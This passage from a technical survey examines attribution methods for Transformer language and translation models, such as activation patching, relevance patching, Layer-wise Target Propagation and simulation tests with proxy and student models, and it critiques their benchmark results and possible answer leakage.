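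In the same paper, Voita and colleagues also pruned heads, selecting them through training rather than with LRP. They gave each head a gate and continued training the encoder with a penalty for open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15. Heads with recognisable roles were generally removed last, which Voita and colleagues see as support for the LRP results.

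That support is indirect, because the remaining heads could adapt while the encoder continued training. The small drop in BLEU shows that a retrained encoder can work with few heads, but the original encoder may still have used the others. To test the LRP ranking directly, one would switch off heads in order of relevance, without further training, and compare the results with those from switching off heads in random order.

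### Activation patching

Switching off a component creates the same problem as deleting a word, because later layers may never have received zeros from it before. Activation patching instead uses a hidden state that the model computed for another input:

1. Run the model on an original input and on a similar patch input, and save the hidden states.
2. Run the original input again, but replace one hidden state with the matching state from the patch input.
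3. Let the later layers continue as usual, and measure how much the output changes.

For a hidden state $n$, an original input $x$, a patch input $x'$ and an output measure $L$, the effect is

$$c(n) = L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

averaged over many pairs of inputs. In a translation model, for example, one could replace the encoder state at "your" with the state at "my" from an otherwise identical sentence and see whether the decoder changes its pronoun. Unlike Value Zeroing, which puts zeros in place of a value vector, this measures the difference between two real inputs. The result therefore depends on the second sentence. If both sentences contain "your", replacing the state may change little, even if the model depends on it.

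Patching gives the actual effect of an intervention, but it needs a separate run for each hidden state. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass by multiplying the change in each state by the gradient:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

This estimate assumes that the slope stays the same. Suppose a state is 2 for the original input and −1 for the patch input, and the output is the ReLU of that state. Patching lowers the output from 2 to 0, a change of −2, but the estimate is (−1 − 2) × 1 = −3.

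### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient in this formula with a coefficient from LRP, while keeping the same number of passes. If a hidden state's relevance is its value times some coefficient, relevance patching multiplies that coefficient by the change in the state. (In the ReLU example, it would also give −3.)

They tested both estimates on prompts like "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "John". In the patch prompts, the two names swap roles. The output measure was the difference between the logits of the two names. These are some of the correlations with activation patching, averaged or computed over 100 pairs of prompts:

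| Model | Component | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 small | Feed-forward outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | Attention outputs | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| GPT-2 large | Feed-forward outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | Attention outputs | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Qwen2-7B | Feed-forward outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |

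Across eight models and three kinds of component, relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The improvement was often very large for feed-forward outputs. But in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, its correlation was only 0.55 to 0.62, so relevance patching is not yet a safe substitute for activation patching in large models.

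In these experiments, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used special rules for normalisation, activation functions and multiplicative gates, but none for attention. The results fit Ali and colleagues' finding that the treatment of normalisation matters a great deal, but they don't show how LRP should treat attention, so they don't favour either CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

In another experiment, they looked for small sets of internal features that determine whether a model chooses a singular or plural verb. They kept only the selected features active and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Relevance patching did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps and took much less computation. All the models in both experiments were decoder-only.

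### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, use no patch input. They start from the output vector for the chosen token, which determines its logit, and carry that vector backward through the model. They score each word or component by multiplying its own vector by the one that reaches it. Within attention, their default settings give a weight of one half to the values and one quarter each to the queries and keys. The method takes one forward and one backward pass.

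They tested its word scores by replacing the top-ranked words with zeros, then by keeping only those words and replacing the others. The results below for the decoder-only model Llama-3.1-8B show the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better:

| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
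| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, average | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Averaged attention weights came close to the new method on questions about a passage, where one short span contains the answer. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, every other method, including attention, did much worse. This suggests attention may be a good guide for some tasks and a poor one for others, even in the same model. The comparison didn't include AttnLRP or CP-LRP, so it doesn't show whether the new method is better than relevance propagation.

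Because zero vectors can produce unusual behaviour, Jantsch and colleagues also compared their scores with activation patching for the model's 1,024 attention heads. On 200 prompts of the kind used for relevance patching, the Pearson correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was 0.91 among heads with a clear effect but only 0.39 among all heads. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the low figure to about 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. The scores are useful for finding the main heads, but researchers should still patch those heads to confirm their effects.

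In a separate test that switched heads and neurons on and off, Layer-wise Target Propagation did best on factual statements. On the name prompts, however, ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored higher, at 92.9 against 86.9. Layer-wise Target Propagation found a small set of useful components sooner, but its score fell when the test later restored components that worked against the correct name.

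### Subject-verb agreement

We can use grammar to determine which word a model ought to rely on, without removing any words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues applied this to 29,000 examples they collected from natural text. They used a parser to find each verb's subject and explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms.

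The table shows how often a method's two highest-scoring tokens included the subject, counting only cases where the model chose the correct verb:

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Not tested | 87% | 69% |
| CP-LRP | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Gradient size | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient × input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

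AttnLRP was best on Llama and tied for best on BERT-base, while ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2. Larger versions of the three models gave similar rankings. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the best method differs between model families. The BERT result contrasts with experiments by You and colleagues, where CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out scores on short film reviews.

The benchmark depends on correct labels. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier version of the task had labeled the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit's reported ranking score on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 out of 1 in the earlier work and 0.81 on the new benchmark.

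Even with correct labels, the subject isn't necessarily the only word a model uses. In "these keys are", "these" also shows that the verb should be plural, and a faithful map might highlight it. Using the subject as the reference is still safer than using a word alignment, because the test concerns one grammatical choice with few possible cues. GPT-2 and Llama have only a decoder and BERT has only an encoder, so none of these models has cross-attention. Since the best method differs even between GPT-2 and Llama, the results give little basis for choosing a method for a translation model.

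## Can a second model use the scores to reproduce the first model's output?

A simulation test gives one model's attribution scores to a second model. If the scores show what the first model used, they should help the second predict the first one's output. Deletion and patching tests, by contrast, change the first model's inputs or hidden states and measure the effect on its output. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trace the idea of simulation to experiments in which people tried to predict a model's answers, first without explanations and then with them. Using a network instead of people makes the test cheaper and removes human judgement.

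### Predicting a word from its highest-scoring words

Li and colleagues ran such a test on translation models in 2020. At each output step, they used an attribution method to pick the $k$ highest-scoring source words and the $k$ highest-scoring prefix words. They then trained a small network, the proxy, to predict the translation model's top-ranked word from the selected words alone.

Suppose the model has translated part of "You cannot bring your dog here" as "Vous ne pouvez pas amener votre" and ranks "chien" (dog) highest for the next word. With $k = 1$, the proxy can easily predict "chien" if the attribution method picks "dog" and "votre", but it has little useful information if the method picks "here" and "ne".

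The measure of success is the proxy's perplexity on sentences it hasn't seen:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log Q\big(f(c_t) \mid W_k(c_t)\big)\right)$$

Here $c_t$ is the source and prefix at step $t$, $f(c_t)$ is the translation model's top word, $W_k(c_t)$ contains the selected words, $Q$ is the proxy's probability and $N$ is the number of predictions. Lower perplexity is better. A proxy that always gave the right word a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it 0.01 would have 100.

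A weak proxy might fail even with well-chosen words, so Li and colleagues tried a feed-forward network, a recurrent network and a self-attention network. The choice made little difference. For prediction difference on their smaller German-English dataset, the perplexities were 5.8, 5.7 and 5.5. When they gave the selected words to the original translation model and masked the rest, the perplexity was 54.3, because that model had never learned to translate from two words. Training a proxy avoids this problem, as retraining does in ROAR, but in both cases the new model may learn to use clues that the original model did not use.

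They compared attention, prediction difference, the size of the gradient, and gradient × input summed over each word's vector. The models translated German, Chinese and French into English, and each language pair had a smaller and a larger dataset. These are the perplexities for Transformers with the self-attention proxy and $k = 1$:

| Method | German, smaller | German, larger | Chinese, smaller | Chinese, larger | French, smaller | French, larger |
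|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 5.5 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Gradient size | 10.8 | 15.1 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| Attention | 13.9 | 17.0 | 30.8 | 27.3 | 12.1 | 41.1 |
| Gradient × input | 119.5 | 197.4 | 180.9 | 263.5 | 155.4 | 163.7 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column. The order also held on the smaller German dataset when Li and colleagues selected more words, and when the prefix came from the model's own translation instead of a human one. This ranking doesn't always match the ranking by alignment error rate. On one Chinese-English test set, attention agreed with human alignments better than gradient size did (42.1% error versus 49.3%).

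This consistency makes the ranking a reliable measure of how well the selected words predict the output. It does not show whether the translation model used those words, because an attribution method can take the output word into account when it selects them. For example, a method could pick the source's full stop whenever the model writes "the" and a comma whenever it writes "of". The proxy would soon learn to predict both words well from the punctuation, although the punctuation did not influence the model's choice. None of the four methods works like this, but a statistical aligner comes close, because it would pick "dog" for "chien" without running the translation model.

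Li and colleagues suggest that prediction difference did well because its selections were more repetitive. On the smaller German dataset, it produced 1.62 million distinct combinations of selected words and output word, compared with 2.62 million for gradient × input. A proxy can learn frequent combinations more easily, whether or not the translation model relies on them.

### Adding the map to a student's attention

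Li and colleagues' proxy receives only a few words. In their 2026 study, Nourbakhsh and colleagues give a new translation model the whole source sentence and the whole map:

1. A trained model, the teacher, receives a source sentence and its human translation, and an attribution method computes a map of source tokens against target tokens.
2. An untrained model, the student, learns to translate from the same sentence pairs, with each map altering its attention.
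3. At test time, the student receives a new source sentence and its map, and writes a translation. BLEU measures how closely this matches the human translation.

The baseline was a student trained without maps. The teachers were Marian-MT, with about 74 million parameters, and the multilingual mBART, with 610 million. The students had the same basic design as Marian-MT and trained on 220,000 sentence pairs from German, French or Arabic into English.

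The maps came from eight methods: attention, Value Zeroing, saliency, gradient × input, layer gradient × activation, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between noisy copies of the input and randomly chosen baselines.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues combined the map with the student's match scores just before the softmax, in four ways. With $A$ for the match scores and $E$ for the map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the new match scores are

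$$A + E, \qquad A \odot E, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(A + E), \qquad \text{or} \quad E \text{ alone}$$

If a match score is 2 and the map's score is 0.1, addition gives 2.1, multiplication 0.2, averaging 1.05 and replacement 0.1. Multiplication can change a strong match far more than addition can. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe multiplication as a gate that suppresses positions with low scores, but this holds only for positive match scores. A match score of −2 becomes −0.2, which increases the attention on that position.

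Multiplication nearly always gave the highest BLEU and averaging usually the lowest. These are the results for multiplication in the encoder's self-attention:

| Map | German, Marian-MT | German, mBART | French, Marian-MT | French, mBART | Arabic, Marian-MT | Arabic, mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 25.8 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 | 33.5 | 32.7 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
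| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 28.2 | 37.6 | 37.5 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| Saliency | 33.8 | 28.4 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 28.4 | 37.7 | 38.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.8 | 40.1 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 32.2 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 39.0 | 55.8 | 59.7 | 66.4 | 73.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 | 54.1 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 74.4 |

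Attention and Value Zeroing scored far higher than the other methods, and GradientSHAP scored lowest in every column. Altering four of the student's eight heads instead of all eight made little difference. For Marian-MT's attention maps in German, BLEU was 47.2 with four heads altered and 45.8 with eight.

The two leading methods diverged on mBART's German maps, where Value Zeroing scored 51.4 and attention only 39.0. With addition instead of multiplication, attention scored 25.0, slightly below the baseline. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that mBART puts high attention weights on the last source token for every output token. Value Zeroing probably avoids this problem because removing a short value vector changes little, however much attention it receives.

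Nourbakhsh and colleagues repeated the experiment with Marian-MT's own translations, which is closer to the original idea of simulation. Without maps, the German student scored 54.6 BLEU against the teacher's output. With multiplication, attention maps raised the score to 75.4, Value Zeroing to 74.2, integrated gradients to 67.3 and GradientSHAP to 59.7. The best results for French and Arabic were 83.0 and 82.8, both with Value Zeroing.

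Some results may be unreliable, though. Saliency and gradient × input differ by at most 0.8 BLEU in the table, but they scored 73.4 and 62.2 with the teacher's own French-to-English translations. A difference that large between two usually similar methods suggests that some training runs went badly.

### Why did cross-attention do worse than the encoder?

Adding attribution maps to the student's cross-attention mostly lowered BLEU, although cross-attention is the natural place for them because it also relates source tokens to target tokens. Replacing the student's cross-attention match scores with attention maps from Marian-MT lowered BLEU from 25.8 to 15.7 for German and from 40.7 to 13.7 for Arabic. The largest gain for any method was 4.7 points, from integrated gradients with multiplication in French.

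Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the student's own prefix causes the problem. During training, each target token lines up with its own part of the map. At test time, if the student writes one extra word early on, every later word gets the part of the map meant for a different word. This explanation is reasonable, and giving the student the human prefix at test time too would test it.

The encoder's self-attention doesn't have this problem, but both sides of its grid are source tokens, so the map doesn't fit there in any obvious way. The 2026 paper doesn't explain how it fits the map to the grid. *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025) describes padding the map with zeros until the sizes match.

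If the later experiments used the same layout, the scores would have a strange effect on the encoder's attention. When "She does not sleep" is translated as "Sie schläft nicht", the fourth source word, "sleep", corresponds to the second German word, "schläft", so the map has a high score in row four, column two. In the encoder's grid, that cell controls how much "sleep" attends to the second source word, "does". The teacher's scores may not connect "sleep" with "does" at all, and the cell gets a high score only because the translation of "sleep" comes second.

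The student could still learn that extra attention from "sleep" to the second position means the translation of "sleep" belongs in second place. The encoder receives the entire map before the student generates its first word, so it can pass on the planned word order from the start. Nourbakhsh and colleagues likewise suggest that the encoder works better because it makes information about the future output available to the whole sequence.

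### Do the maps give away the answer?

Each test map comes from the translation that the student has to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use BLEU only to compare methods. But a map can reveal how long the translation is, where each source word's translation goes, and which source words need several target words. A student could use this information without learning anything about how the teacher chose its words.

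One of the paper's examples illustrates the problem. The German "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre" has the nine-word reference translation "I thought that would be the end of it." The baseline student wrote "I thought it was finished", a good translation in five words. Of the eight students given Marian-MT's maps, seven wrote exactly nine words and one wrote eight. The student with integrated gradients wrote "I thought it would have been over with it." The German doesn't require nine English words, so the students probably got the length from the maps. This is only one sentence, but information about length would help throughout the test, because BLEU penalises translations that are too short.

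The 2025 paper contains a stronger test of whether such information is enough, although it wasn't designed for that purpose. Nourbakhsh and colleagues built maps without a teacher by marking every pair of source and target words with the same part of speech, such as two nouns or two verbs. They multiplied these maps into the encoder's self-attention, as they did with the attribution maps:

| Language pair | No map | Saliency | Attention | Value Zeroing | Parts of speech |
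|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 28.8 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| Spanish to Italian | 29.1 | 29.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| German to English | 16.9 | 16.7 | 22.4 | 23.7 | 21.1 |
| English to Danish | 13.9 | 15.4 | 38.7 | 26.4 | 21.9 |

In two of the four language pairs, the part-of-speech maps beat every attribution method. These maps contain no information about the teacher, so they can't explain its decisions, but they do contain information about the correct translation, including which positions hold nouns and verbs. A large gain in BLEU is therefore possible without any explanation of the teacher.

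The comparison isn't quite even, because the 2025 experiments reduced each attribution map to one link per source token, while a part-of-speech map can link a noun to every noun in the translation. The attribution maps might have done better with their full scores. That would affect the ranking, but not the 14.7-point BLEU gain for French that the part-of-speech maps achieved without a teacher.

The 2026 study has two other controls. With multiplication, random maps lowered BLEU by 2.1 to 2.9 points, and nearly diagonal maps, which link words in roughly the same positions, lowered it by 2.9 to 4.2 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the useful maps must encode a meaningful alignment. That seems right, but neither control contains information about which words correspond in a particular sentence pair, so they can't distinguish a good explanation from a good alignment. A better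 control would be a map that an aligner such as fast_align makes from the source and the human translation. If that map helped the student as much as the teacher's attention did, the experiment would be another test of alignment, with the same weaknesses as alignment error rate.

All eight methods benefit from the leak, but perhaps not equally. A method could rank first because its maps show the word order most clearly, even if another method represents the teacher more faithfully.

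### Predicting the map itself

To find out why some maps help more than others, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another Transformer, the Attributor, to predict the teacher's map from a source sentence and its translation. It has three encoder and three decoder layers. For each target token, it takes a learned weighted average of the match scores from several cross-attention heads, then applies a softmax to get a distribution over source tokens. Training reduces the KL divergence between this distribution and the teacher's map.

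They then checked how many of the three highest-scoring source tokens the Attributor got right for each target token. If the teacher's top three are "dog", "your" and "bring" and the Attributor's are "dog", "your" and "here", the overlap is two thirds. For Marian-MT's maps of human translations, the correlation between this overlap and the student's BLEU was between 0.88 and 0.97 across methods. The correlation between BLEU and KL divergence was much weaker, at 0.27 to 0.56. It was also positive, so maps that the Attributor reproduced less accurately by this measure tended to help the student more. This was largely because Value Zeroing had both high divergence and high BLEU.

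Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that a student benefits most from maps that a Transformer can imitate, and that only the few highest scores matter much. The correlations support this, but each is calculated from only eight methods. The Attributor's design also favours attention. Its output comes from averaged cross-attention match scores, and the attention maps are averages of cross-attention weights, so it should reproduce them easily.

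If the scores make the first model's output easy for a second model to predict, that isn't evidence that they're faithful either. Scores taken from a bilingual dictionary would do well on this test, as they would on word alignment, regardless of how the first model produced its output.

### Were the methods compared fairly?

The eight maps differ in which part of the teacher they describe. Attention and Value Zeroing scores are averages over all layers. Layer gradient × activation assigns scores to the encoder's final states, and the other gradient-based methods assign scores to the word vectors that enter the first layer.

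Layer gradient × activation is the same calculation as gradient × input, but applied to the final encoder states instead of the word vectors, so comparing the two shows the effect of this choice. Using the encoder states raised BLEU by 3.4 to 5.8 points in the six columns of the main table, while gradient × input, saliency and DeepLIFT never differed from one another by more than 0.8. Part of the gap between attention and integrated gradients may therefore come from where the researchers took the scores rather than from how the methods work.

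Scoring word vectors is also harder, because the scores have to account for context mixing. A map of encoder states can leave it out, which makes the alignment neater and perhaps more useful to the student. With Marian-MT, the three most successful methods did produce more concentrated maps than the others, so the test may favor methods that leave out context mixing.

The gradient-based maps also have no signs, because Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that norms worked better than averages. Similarly, Li and colleagues' signed version of gradient × input came last by a wide margin. Students that used the unsigned version did about as well as those that used saliency, which suggests that the signed version did poorly because it added up positive and negative scores, rather than because it multiplied the gradient by the word vector. These poor results don't show that the signs are wrong, since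 a student that needs to find the matching source word may have little use for knowing that another word counted against the output.

The two simulation tests also gave different results for attention. Li and colleagues found that gradient size beat attention on all six datasets, while attention beat saliency, essentially the same gradient method, in every column of the student experiment's results. Li and colleagues' proxy uses only the top-scoring words, including words from the prefix, whereas the student uses a complete map of scores for the source. The student experiment left out most removal methods, including prediction difference, the best method in the first test, because of the computation they require.

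Neither study included relevance propagation. Li and colleagues' test would suit it better than the student experiment, because relevance propagation scores source and prefix words together, and a proxy can use both. The student experiment would discard the prefix scores and so lose the balance between source and prefix, which Voita and colleagues set out to measure.
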